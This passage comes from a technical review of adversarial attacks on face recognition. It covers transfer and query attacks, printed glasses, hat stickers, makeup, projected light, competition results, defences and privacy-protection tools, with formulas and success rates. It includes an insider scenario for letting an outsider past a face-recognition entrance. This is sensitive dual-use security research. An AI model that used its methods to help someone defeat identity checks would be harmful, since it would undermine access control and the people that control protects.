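A change that helps on only one of the models does little to lower the sum. Zhong and Deng's own method, DFANet, imitates such an ensemble with a single model. The convolutional layers of the model detect local patterns in the picture, and DFANet sets a random selection of their outputs to zero at every step, so that each step attacks a slightly different network. The table shows the average success rates for the twelve combinations.

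| Vector attack | Without DFANet (%) | With DFANet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iterative only | 27.8 | 63.5 |
| with momentum | 39.1 | 85.2 |
| with momentum and random transformations | 78.7 | 88.3 |

DFANet more than doubled the success rate of the first two attacks but added less than 10 percentage points to the third, so its effect partly overlaps with that of the third attack. These four models also share an architecture and differ only in their training data, which makes transfer easier.

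Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation*, used four less similar models: FaceNet, MobileFace, IRSE50 and IR152. (Fengfan Zhou also led the study of pictures that match two people.) Their method, beneficial perturbation feature augmentation (BPFA), makes the surrogate resist the attack. While the attacker changes the picture to reduce the loss, the software changes the network's intermediate features to increase it. If $\omega$ is one of these features, the software replaces it with

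$$\omega+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\omega\mathcal{L})$$

where $\eta$ is a small step. The attacker then has to find pixel changes that work even though the network is pushing back. To save time, BPFA takes the gradient for the features from the previous step, which the software has already calculated.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of different people from LFW and tried to make each pair match, again with a limit of 10 levels and a false accept rate of 0.1%. The table gives the averages for the twelve combinations of surrogate and target.

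| Attack | Without BPFA (%) | With BPFA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iterative vector attack | 21.5 | 33.3 |
| with DFANet | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| with random transformations | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| with momentum, random transformations and DFANet | 52.2 | 54.8 |

DFANet added only about 8 points to the basic attack here, compared with 36 in Zhong and Deng's test. BPFA clearly improved the basic attack but gave the strongest combination less than 3 points. (For two other attacks, the paper prints a row of results for LFW that is identical to the one for its second dataset, CelebA-HQ. This is probably a copying error, and the table leaves those attacks out.)

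Even these averages overstate how well attacks usually transferred. The basic attack succeeded in 65% of attempts from MobileFace to IRSE50 and 74% in the other direction, but averaged only 12% over the other ten combinations. On the surrogate, every attack always succeeded. An outsider who doesn't know how closely the surrogate resembles the target therefore can't tell whether an attack has a good chance of success or is almost certain to fail.

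### Retraining copies of the surrogate

The largest improvement came from building many surrogates out of one. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) calls this diverse parameters augmentation (DPA). Published embedding models usually lack the final training layer, so DPA adds a new one with random weights. It then trains the network twice on a separate collection of faces, once starting from the published weights and once from random weights. Each run lasts 35 epochs, or passes through the data, and DPA saves a copy of the network about every five epochs.

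This gives about 16 networks, including the original. The attacker lowers the average distance to the target over all of them, while beneficial perturbations inside each network counteract this. The table compares DPA with the older input diversity method on LFW, using a limit of 10 levels and thresholds set at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Each row uses one model as the surrogate and the other three as targets. Each cell gives the success rates in per cent, first for input diversity and then for DPA.

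| Surrogate | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – | 46.9 / 99.4 | 21.7 / 90.3 | 14.4 / 96.4 |
| IRSE50 | 59.9 / 74.4 | – | 47.5 / 89.8 | 97.7 / 98.3 |
| FaceNet | 18.6 / 42.6 | 32.2 / 65.0 | – | 18.5 / 56.9 |
| MobileFace | 18.4 / 67.7 | 97.3 / 98.2 | 32.9 / 90.8 | – |

The average rose from 42% to 81%, and on CelebA-HQ from 45% to 76%. DPA also did much better than the strongest combination in the BPFA paper, which averaged 55% on the same four models. But FaceNet remained a poor surrogate with DPA. It is an older model that takes a larger crop than the usual 112 pixels, and either could be the reason.

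More varied copies seem to make the attack more successful. An attack computed on the original surrogate network, MobileFace, alone succeeded against the target, FaceNet, in 7.5% of attempts. Adding only the final copy from each training run raised this to 33.6%, and adding the intermediate copies raised it to 67.9%. The beneficial perturbations raised it to 90.8%, but that stage also transforms the input picture, and the researchers did not measure the two effects separately.

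DPA has an advantage in this comparison because it uses many networks and extra training data, while the older methods apparently attacked a single network. An ensemble of about 16 separately trained public models would be a fairer baseline, but the main comparisons don't include one. They do include LGV, an older method that also retrains the surrogate. LGV succeeded in 19.6% of attempts against IRSE50, compared with 73.4% for the basic attack, so the settings may not have suited it.

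Adversarial training gave the targets some protection. It reduced the success rate of DPA examples computed on MobileFace from 91% to 43% against FaceNet, but only from 68% to 55% against IR152.

All these tables measure transfer between embedding models. Zhong and Deng also report that altered LFW photographs fooled four commercial services, which is better evidence about whole face recognition systems.

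### Learning from the system's answers

A query attack needs no surrogate model, but the attacker must be able to query the system repeatedly. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, assumed that the attacker sees only the system's decision, which is "same person" or "different people" in verification and a name in identification. The attacker gets no similarity score or gradient. A small change to the picture usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from one answer whether the change helped.

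The attack gets round this by starting from a picture that already succeeds. For impersonation, this is the target's own photograph, and for dodging it is random noise. The search then moves towards the attacker's photograph $x$ while keeping the answer it wants. It looks for the picture $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\|x'-x\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{C}(x')=1$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is 1 if the system gives the wanted answer and 0 otherwise. In each round, the software makes a slightly different candidate from the current picture and submits it. If the candidate is closer to $x$ and still gets the wanted answer, it becomes the current picture. Otherwise the software discards it and tries again.

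Purely random candidates would almost never be closer. With the 37,632 values of a 112 by 112 colour crop, nearly every random step is at right angles to the direction of $x$. If the distance to $x$ is 10 and the software takes a random step of length 1, the new distance is about $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}$, or 10.05. Dong and colleagues therefore add a pull towards the original and use

$$x'+\tilde z+\mu(x-x')$$

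as the candidate, with $\tilde z$ as the random part. If $\mu$ is too large, most candidates lose the wanted answer, and if it is too small, the search barely moves. The software adjusts it by multiplying $\mu$ by $e^{P-1/5}$, where $P$ is the share of recent candidates that succeeded. With a success rate of 40%, $\mu$ grows by 22%, and with no successes it shrinks by 18%.

Two shortcuts further reduce the number of queries. The software draws the random part on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points and enlarges it to the size of the picture, which reduces the number of values from 37,632 to 6,075. It also changes only a twentieth of these values in each round and is more likely to choose those that were part of earlier successful steps.

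The search keeps only pictures that fool the system, so more queries make the change less visible but don't raise the success rate. Dong's group tested 500 pairs from LFW for each goal on SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The table gives the root-mean-square change per colour value for ArcFace, on a scale from 0 to 255, calculated from the paper's average squared errors. The boundary attack is an older method based on a random walk.

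| Queries | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation, boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The older attack did almost as well with 100,000 queries, so the new method's advantage is that it needs fewer. Based on a few example pictures, Dong and colleagues judged that 2,000 queries were enough to produce a change people could not see. Impersonation was harder in identification, where the target had to be the best match in a gallery of 500 people, and the change for ArcFace after 10,000 queries was 2.4 levels instead of 1.6.

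These tests again gave the embedding models prepared crops. The researchers also attacked a Tencent verification service, but with only ten pairs and at most 10,000 queries each. The average change was about 13 levels, roughly eight times as large as for ArcFace. The difference might be due to the service's own processing, its embedding model, or the match threshold of 90 that the researchers chose.

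The attack is more realistic when the operator allows many attempts. Nobody could present 5,000 versions of their face at a staffed gate, but an online service that accepts uploaded pictures might process that many. Zhong and Deng point out that the target system can detect so many queries fairly easily. The attack also adjusts $\mu$ toward a success rate of only one in five, so the operator would probably see a long series of nearly identical pictures, many of which failed to match.

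### Makeup and other generated changes

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each pair of photographs. An attacker can instead train a generator, as Bose and Aarabi did for face detectors. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement, which uses three networks. The generator alters the face, the discriminator learns to distinguish altered faces from real ones, and a surrogate embedding model measures how close the altered face is to the target. The generator learns to produce faces that the discriminator classifies as real and that the surrogate measures as close to the target.

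Adv-Makeup, which Bangjie Yin and colleagues published in 2021, uses this approach to produce makeup. Makeup may change some colour values by far more than 10 levels and still look ordinary, because people expect to see it on a face. Zhou and colleagues left Adv-Makeup out of their BPFA comparisons because those comparisons limited the change to each colour value. Huang and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, describe Adv-Makeup's attacks as transferring well but having limited effect.

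Huang et al.'s generator changes the whole face slightly and trains against several surrogates, chosen to differ as much as possible. It also tries to produce a picture that matches two people. In the attack they describe, an employee who wants to let an outsider into a building uploads an altered photograph to the company's face database, and the outsider then walks up to the camera with an unaltered face. An anti-spoofing model at the entrance has nothing to detect, because the adversarial example is in the database. In an example on a commercial service, the outsider's similarity to the altered photograph was 70%, just above the default threshold of about 68%.

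The success rate doesn't measure whether this plan would get past an administrator. The generator adds its changes to the outsider's photograph, so the result still looks like the outsider. Huang et al. expect it to pass an administrator's inspection because it looks natural, but an administrator who compared it with the employee's other photographs might well notice a different person.

### The 2025 challenge

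Researchers usually test their own attacks on models they have picked themselves. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the organisers made the attacks and other teams supplied the defences, held as part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In the resilience track, teams submitted face recognition models meant to keep working under attack. In the detection track, they submitted filters that classify a picture as clean or adversarial.

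The teams trained on pictures from CelebA and LFW that the organisers had altered with ten attacks, including MI-FGSM, input diversity and an evolutionary attack. The teams' systems had no information about the ArcFace model that served as the surrogate. The secret test set contained good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications, with 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The dodging attacks used a grid of black lines, flipped significant bits, and two gradient methods, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The impersonation attacks used only the two gradient methods. PI-FGSM was also in the training data, although the paper describes the test attacks as unseen.

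The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for the best submission from each team in the resilience track.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black lines, dodging | 71.1 | 73.2 | 53.8 |
| Flipped bits, dodging | 81.8 | 99.95 | 95.0 |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0 | 20.8 | 41.3 |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8 | 13.9 | 46.8 |
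| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1 | 10.9 | 47.1 |

The crude distortions, which Goswami and colleagues had already tried in 2018, damaged the two leading models far more than the transferred gradient attacks did. Team-Roma, which blurred each picture before giving it to a FaceNet model, won with a robustness score of 0.51 out of 1. The score is the share of attacks that fail, multiplied by one minus the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejections are equally common.

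Tremoço and colleagues attribute SI-FGSM's low success to the blur, but they give no results for the same model without it. FaceNet may instead have been too different from the ArcFace surrogate for the attack to transfer. In Zhou and colleagues' BPFA tests, the basic attack also transferred poorly to FaceNet, and those tests used no blur. The SaeidUCC result is also not good evidence against adversarial training. That team's adversarially trained model had an equal error rate of 39% on clean pairs, so many of the attacks counted as successful were probably errors the model would have made anyway.

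The organisers conclude that dodging was consistently more damaging than impersonation. With the same gradient attacks, this was true of Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent but not of SaeidUCC. In RobFR's white-box tests, impersonation had mostly been more damaging.

### Filtering out adversarial faces

The filters in the detection track appear to have done better than the models in the resilience track.

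| Submission | Attacks missed (%) | Clean pictures flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19 | 3.47 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16 | 16.98 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49 | 15.21 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73 | 0.43 |
| SaeidUCC | 100 | 0 |

BioLab's winning filter was a small network designed to detect fine pixel patterns. The team trained it to identify which attack produced each picture, then added up the scores for all ten attacks to decide whether the picture was adversarial.

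A false alarm rate of 3.47% would be a serious problem at most checkpoints. Suppose a system processes a million pictures, 100 of which are adversarial. The winning filter would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 34,700 clean pictures, so only about one alarm in 350 would be correct. Team-Roma's filter would flag about 4,300 clean pictures and miss about 9 of the attacks. An operator could ask flagged people to take another photograph, but this would also let an attacker try again.

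The filters were weakest on the black lines, which are easily visible to people. Tremoço and colleagues measured how well each filter ranked attacked pictures above clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Team-Roma's filter scored 0.99 overall but only 0.77 on the black lines, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai filters scored above 0.93 on them. The training attacks were mostly computed noise, and a filter trained to detect it may miss other kinds of distortion.

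The results also don't show how much a filter would add to a working system. The detection track counted every altered picture as an attack, whether or not it would have fooled a matcher. No team's filter ran in front of its recognition model. The organisers computed their gradient attacks against an embedding model alone, so the challenge did not test any filter against an attacker who was trying to evade it.

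## Glasses, hats, makeup and light used against embedding models

Someone in front of a camera can change only what the camera sees, for example with printed eyeglass frames, a sticker on a hat, makeup or light projected onto the face. The camera, the detector and the alignment step all process the result before it reaches the embedding model.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 attacks. The attacker wears glasses, a hat or a mask in 12 of them, stickers in 13 and makeup in five. Another five use infrared light or lasers, and the remaining five project patterns onto the face or change the lighting. One of the 40, the mask patches by Kaziakhmedov and colleagues, targets the MTCNN detector rather than an embedding model.

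### How printing, pose and lighting enter the objective

Very small pixel changes do not survive printing. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) reports a digital test on 20 people in which changes to the whole face, averaging only 1.7 levels per pixel, fooled a recognition network every time. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, about 13 times as large as the changes themselves. A wearable pattern therefore has to make large changes in a small area. It also has to work in many different photographs of the same person.

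For dodging an embedding model $f$, the attacker can write these requirements as

$$\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\cos\big(f(A(x,t(p))),\,a\big)\Big]+\kappa_1\,TV(p)+\kappa_2\,NPS(p)$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, and $a$ is the vector of the wearer's enrolled photograph. $A(x,t(p))$ is photograph $x$ with the pattern pasted on after a random transformation $t$. For impersonation, the attacker instead maximises the similarity to the target's vector. The 2016 team used a classifier's loss instead of cosine similarity, but the rest was much the same.

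The photographs in $X$ cover changes in pose and expression, while $T$ contains transformations for the different ways an accessory can sit on the face. In each step, Sharif and colleagues randomly shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip a little.

The term $TV$, for total variation, is a smoothness penalty like the one Kaziakhmedov's group used:

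$$TV(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{ij}^2+h_{ij}^2}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the difference in value between the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ and the pixel just below it, and $h_{ij}$ is its difference from the pixel just to the right. A pixel that differs from one neighbour by 0.3 and from the other by 0.4 adds 0.5 to the sum. Smooth patterns look more natural than abrupt changes, and cameras record them more reliably.

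The last term is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour $\hat p$ and a set $P$ of colours that the printer can reproduce, it is

$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{c\in P}|\hat p-c|$$

A printable colour scores zero because one of the distances is zero. The team reduced more than 10,000 printable colours to 30 to save computing time. Because the score is the product of 30 distances, a colour that is 0.6 away from every one of them, on a scale where each colour channel runs from 0 to 1, scores only about 0.0000002. The penalty therefore has little effect except on colours far from nearly all the printable ones. This may be why Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, found that the penalty made no difference and left it out.

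Distance and alignment both shrink the pattern before it reaches the embedding model. Komkov and Petiushko pasted their sticker onto a face photograph 600 pixels wide, then reduced the result to ArcFace's 112-pixel crop. Resizing blends the colours at the sticker's edge with the colours around it, and an attacker who pastes the sticker straight onto the small crop misses this effect.

An attacker can prepare for different lighting by adding random brightness changes to $T$. According to Wang and colleagues, Inderjeet Singh and colleagues prepared adversarial eyeglasses for different lighting in 2021 using curriculum learning, which starts with easy cases and gradually adds harder ones. Here, that would mean small brightness changes before large ones.

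### Printed eyeglasses against closed-set classifiers

Sharif's team attacked closed-set classifiers, which always pick a person from a fixed list unless the operator adds a threshold. Systems that compare embedding vectors are open-set, meaning they can also return "no match".

For the 2016 tests, the team added a small final layer to VGG Face and trained it on about 40 photographs per person. One version recognised ten people and the other 143. Both were trained to recognise three members of the team, who wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

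Without glasses, the networks identified all three people correctly in every photograph. With the printed frames, dodging succeeded in at least 97% of photographs for five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the ten-person network still recognised the wearer every time. Enlarging his frames from about 6% to 10% of the picture raised the success rate to 80%. He was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him.

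Impersonation was much less consistent. The table shows how often the network classified the image as the target, and how often it did so with a probability above a threshold.

| People on the list | Target | Named as the target (%) | Also above the threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| 10 | another team member | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16.1 | 0 |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
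| 143 | Colin Powell | 16.2 | 0 |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

The average success rate was 68% without a threshold and 54% with one, but two of the six attempts never passed the threshold. Each wearer tried only one target per network, so the results can't show whether success depended on the wearer, the target or the network.

The team compared the adversarial frames with bare faces, not with ordinary glasses. In their next study, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018; journal version 2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues pasted ordinary-looking frames onto test photographs. A 143-person network built on VGG Face then misidentified people 26.9% of the time, and a ten-person network did so 7.8% of the time. Adding faces with such glasses to the training data cut these rates to about 5% and 3%. Ordinary glasses may therefore explain some of the dodging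 in 2016, but not success rates near 100%. They explain almost none of the impersonations, because ordinary frames produced a match to a chosen target in less than 1% of attempts.

### A generator that designs glasses

The main change in the 2018 study was a generator, a network that designs the frames. The team collected 8,340 pictures of real glasses and transferred their colours and textures to one fixed frame shape. The generator trained against a discriminator and the recognition network, much like the one in AdvFaceGAN. Each update of the generator combined two gradients:

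$$g=\kappa\,g_{\text{real}}+(1-\kappa)\,g_{\text{fool}}$$

When $\kappa$ is close to 1, the updates mostly make the glasses look real, and when it is close to 0, they mostly make the glasses fool the network. For dodging, the second gradient comes from

$$\sum_{i\neq y}F_i-F_y$$

where $F_i$ is the probability of person $i$ and $y$ is the wearer. The probabilities add up to 1, so this expression equals $1-2F_y$. Raising it only lowers the wearer's own probability, and it makes no difference whom the network names instead.

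To replace the non-printability score, the team also photographed a printed palette, found the range of colours in the photograph, and moved every colour in the training pictures to the nearest one in that range. The generator therefore learned only from printable designs.

Sharif and colleagues report an average impersonation success rate of about 70% for the new method and 31% for the earlier one. The earlier method averaged 68% in the six attempts of 2016, so its success appears to depend a good deal on the test. The networks in the new test were trained on many faces with glasses, which may have made them harder to fool. In a user study, participants could tell the older patterns from real designs, and the researchers report that the new glasses were less conspicuous.

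The attack results also need to be compared with each network's error rate when there is no attack. The team built two more classifiers on the OpenFace model, and the one with 143 people identified only 86% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Even after the extra training, it named the wrong person 22% of the time when people wore ordinary glasses. This makes a dodging attack on that network considerably easier.

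### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko attacked an open-set embedding model, a 100-layer version of ArcFace whose weights they had. Their aim was dodging, and they used a printed rectangle on the front of a hat. The sticker bends around the hat, so they modelled its shape as a parabola, $z=a\,x'^2$. A point at distance $x$ from the middle of the flat sticker moves to a sideways distance $x'$, and the length along the paper stays the same:

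$$|x|=\int_0^{|x'|}\sqrt{1+4a^2u^2}\,du$$

With $a=0.1$ per centimetre (an invented value), a point 5 cm from the middle is then about 4.5 cm to the side and 2 cm further back. The paper prints this relation with $x$ and $x'$ swapped, which would stretch the sticker. The researchers also tilted the sticker to match the hat, and varied the bend and tilt slightly during the calculation because they could not measure either exactly.

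Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part. In the main test, they faced the camera in even light, first wearing only the hat and then wearing the hat with a sticker computed for them. Because they wore the same hat both times, the hat itself did not cause the drop in similarity. The researchers also photographed each person with a plain white sticker, but used that picture only to work out the geometry, so the effect of an ordinary sticker is unknown.

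With the adversarial sticker, nine of the ten people had a cosine similarity of at most 0.2 to their own reference photograph. The similarity fell by more than 0.5 for eight of the ten. It fell less for the other two, both children under 10, whose similarity was already lower with the hat alone.

Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate, because it would depend on the operator's threshold. The thresholds they cited for this model ranged from 0.328, for a false accept rate of 10%, to 0.823, for a rate of 0.1%. Nine of the ten people would have failed to match even at 0.328. For almost everyone, the most similar of 1,000 strangers scored higher than the wearer's own photograph. In those cases, a closed-set system would have named a stranger, while an open-set system might have returned no match.

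Four of the participants then wore the same stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. Similarity stayed below 0.2 when they leaned their heads forward and rose as they tilted them back, which hid more of the sticker. The stickers also lowered similarity on other embedding models, but by less.

The attack worked best with the sticker as low as possible, so the participants pulled their hats down to their eyes. The computed patterns often resembled raised eyebrows. Both could affect a detector, which has to place two of its five landmarks on the eyes. But Komkov and Petiushko named no detector and left attacks on detectors to future work.

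### Glasses and forehead patches against ArcFace

Wang and colleagues write that AdvHat showed the 2016 glasses to be ineffective against newer models, but Komkov and Petiushko report no such test. *On adversarial patches* (Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence, from tests of glasses and forehead patches on the same ArcFace model. Two of the researchers acted as the attackers. The researchers photographed a chessboard pattern on the wearer to see how the surface distorted it, and used MTCNN to find the landmarks for alignment. They printed the adversarial patterns in greyscale because printers and cameras both alter colours.

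The goal was impersonation. The table gives the average cosine similarities.

| Patch and photographs | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, training photographs | 0.041 | 0.648 |
| Glasses, new photographs, pasted digitally | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| Glasses, printed and worn | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead, training photographs | −0.053 | 0.221 |
| Forehead, new photographs, pasted digitally | 0.273 | 0.421 |
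| Forehead, printed and worn | 0.323 | 0.391 |

For the glasses, moving to new photographs cost more than printing did. The similarity to the target fell by about 0.20 on new digital photographs and by another 0.09 when the wearer put on the printed frames. The similarity to the wearer rose almost entirely before printing. The team had computed the glasses from only 14 photographs, and a larger and more varied set might have helped more than a better printer. (The forehead results are odd, because the attack scored lower on the photographs it had used than on new ones. The table may contain an error. The paper's loss functions also have their signs swapped, and would produce the opposite of the intended attack.)

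Pautov and colleagues judged the attack successful because the target scored higher than the wearer, which is the rule for a closed-set classifier. In an open-set system, the average scores with the printed glasses would produce a match to both people at a threshold of 0.30, to only the target at 0.33, and to neither at 0.40. If impersonation also required the system to stop recognising the wearer, the attack would therefore succeed only within a narrow range of thresholds. The test included only five photographs with the printed glasses and three with the forehead patch, so even the order of the two scores is uncertain.

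A patch on the nose failed once the team printed it, even after they enlarged it. Larger patches and those closer to the eyes generally worked better.

### Makeup

Makeup can change how a face looks without covering it with an object. In 2021, Guetta and colleagues used it for dodging without access to the target model's weights. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, the attacker first uses a surrogate model to calculate how strongly each part of the face affects the distance between vectors. This produces a heat map similar to the one Ma's group used for detectors. Software then adds virtual makeup where the effect is strongest, and a makeup artist copies the design onto the person's face.

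The artist adds another source of error, because no two applications of makeup are quite the same, whereas a printer can repeat a pattern almost exactly. Other groups blurred the edges of the computed makeup so small mistakes would matter less, or replaced it with tattoo-like eyeshadow patches that are easier to apply consistently. Wang and colleagues rate makeup as harder for people to notice than accessories or stickers, but more expensive and less stable.

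### Visible and infrared light

In the visible light attack that Shen and colleagues published in 2019, a projector shines rapidly alternating frames onto the attacker's face. Human eyes blend the frames together, an effect called persistence of vision, so onlookers see almost nothing unusual. A camera with a short exposure may still record a single frame and its pattern. The attack's success would then depend partly on the camera's exposure time and frame rate, which the attacker does not control.

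Shen's group also made the patterns coarser by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions, rather than choosing each pixel's colour separately. Broad areas of colour are more likely than fine details to survive when a projector throws the pattern onto skin and a camera records it from a different angle.

A later method uses a rapidly flickering light. Many camera sensors have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of a picture one after another, so the flicker can leave bright and dark stripes in the picture that people in the room don't see. Another group lit the face from calculated directions and needed a robotic arm to position the lamp accurately. Wang and colleagues consider light attacks difficult to set up and sensitive to changes in the surroundings.

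Infrared attacks are invisible to people, but many cameras now have filters that block infrared light. Some of these attacks, such as one with infrared lamps on a hat, also disrupt facial landmark detection, so a failed match may result from a badly aligned crop rather than a weakness in the embedding model.

### What happened when the detector found no face

The success rate of a worn attack depends on how the researchers count photographs in which the detector found no face. Suppose a camera takes 100 photographs of someone trying to avoid recognition, the detector misses the face in 20, and the matcher fails to recognise the person in 60 of the other 80. The success rate is 75% if the researchers drop the 20, 80% if they count them as successes, and 60% if they count them as failures. For impersonation, every missed face is a failure, so dropping missed faces makes the attack look more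 successful than it is.

| Study | Model | Role of the detector | Rule for undetected faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | closed-set, VGG Face | not named; the network received aligned faces | none given with the success rates |
| Sharif and colleagues, 2018 | closed-set, VGG Face and OpenFace | not named for the networks; they received aligned faces | none given with the average success rates |
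| Komkov and Petiushko | open-set, ArcFace | not named | none given |
| Pautov and colleagues | open-set, ArcFace | MTCNN placed the landmarks | none given |

An undetected face has no embedding vector, so the average similarities in the two ArcFace studies cover only detected faces. Either every face yielded a usable crop, or the researchers left out those that did not.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of the 40 attacks covers the medium, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the methods used to make each attack robust and inconspicuous. It has no column for the detector, so it does not show how Shen's, Guetta's or Singh's group treated missed faces. The survey describes dodging an embedding model as making the face "undetectable", which does not distinguish a failed match from a missed detection. Only four of the studies it lists, including Guetta's, tested complete systems in uncontrolled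 conditions. In most of the others, researchers photographed people in a laboratory and gave the pictures to a model or an online service.

Large glasses may prevent the detector from finding a face. In digital tests by Singh and colleagues in 2023, a large eyeglass frame without an adversarial pattern lowered the average score from MTCNN's first network to 0.47–0.55, from 0.78–0.93 without the frame. The lower scores are below MTCNN's usual thresholds. Pautov's group also used large frames, but MTCNN still supplied the landmarks, so the effect evidently varies with the frame and the photograph.

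More recent tests on working products don't necessarily fill this gap. In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested cheek patches that targeted the detector, so their results give little information about how well those products' embedding models would resist a worn attack.

### Defences against worn patterns

Some defences look for a suspicious region in the picture. SentiNet, which Wang and colleagues describe, finds the area that most influences the network's output, pastes it onto clean pictures, and checks whether it causes errors there too. This method suits a universal patch, but the hat stickers and ArcFace patches were fitted to individual wearers, so they might have little effect on other faces and go undetected.

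In verification, a defence can also use the enrolled photograph. Peng and colleagues compared parts of the new face with the same parts of the reference face to detect adversarial accessories. A passport gate always has this reference photograph, but a camera searching for unknown people in a crowd does not. The method also has to tolerate ordinary differences, such as new glasses.

Removing a suspicious region is risky when it covers the eyes, because Goswami and colleagues found that embedding models accept far fewer genuine pairs without them. A filter that blanked out adversarial glasses could stop an impersonation, but if it also reacted to ordinary glasses, it would probably leave many honest wearers unrecognised. Other defences therefore rebuild the hidden part with a generative model, which risks inventing features, as does the repair that Ma's group proposed.

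Another approach, called DOA, trains the recognition model on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. Wang and colleagues report that it made face recognition considerably more robust against the eyeglass attack. This is encouraging because the training used rectangles, not glasses, and adversarial training often protects less well against changes the model wasn't trained on.

Sharif and colleagues also reported that their generated glasses remained effective against defences, including a separate network trained to recognise attacks on the VGG Face classifiers. That network used a design that had worked well against changes too small to see. Wang and colleagues found that face recognition researchers had rarely used defences with a mathematical guarantee. An operator with staff at the camera can more simply ask people to take off their glasses and hats.

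## What happens to an attack between the detector and the embedding model

The steps between the detector and the embedding model can change a perturbation that an attacker computed for the embedding model. Cropping may cut part of it off, alignment moves and rescales it, and resampling blends some pixels and skips others.

Most of the evidence comes from research on privacy tools, which people use to alter their photographs before posting them online so that face recognition systems can't match them. These tools carry out dodging attacks by editing image files, so the altered photographs aren't printed or photographed again.

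### Two privacy tools that crop the face first

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, wanted to protect photographs that a company might collect from social media for its gallery. Apart from a normalising factor, their tool looks for the altered photograph $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

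Here $f_1$ to $f_n$ are four surrogate embedding models, and $A$ detects the face, aligns it and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. The gradient passes back through the resizing to the full photograph, so the changes suit the crop the models receive. $G$ blurs the altered picture, which favours broad changes over fine noise. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for a visible difference.

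The researchers used LowKey to alter photographs of 100 people, put the altered photographs into a large gallery, and searched it with unaltered photographs of the same people. In 2021, Amazon Rekognition ranked the right person first in 0.6% of these searches, compared with 93.7% when the gallery photographs were unaltered. For Microsoft's service, the rate fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. With the altered photographs, Rekognition placed the right person among its 50 best matches in 2.4% of searches.

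LowKey protected large photographs less well. In a test with ten people, Rekognition's 50 best matches still included the right person in 32.5% of searches at the strongest setting. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to Rekognition's detection, alignment and rescaling, which affect large photographs more. The rate fell to 11% when the gallery held five photographs of each person instead of about 17, since every extra photograph is another chance of a match.

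*Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) presents TIP-IM, which alters a photograph so that it matches any one of ten chosen strangers instead of the person pictured. TIP-IM uses MTCNN to find and align the face, then computes the changes on the 112-pixel crop. At each step, it adjusts the face towards whichever stranger offers the most progress.

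The paper's results support its abstract's claim of above 95% success only for models whose weights the attacker had. On other models, someone else ranked first in 69% to 87% of searches. In a small test on a Tencent service, one of the ten strangers ranked first in 6 of 20 searches.

### Swapping the face detector

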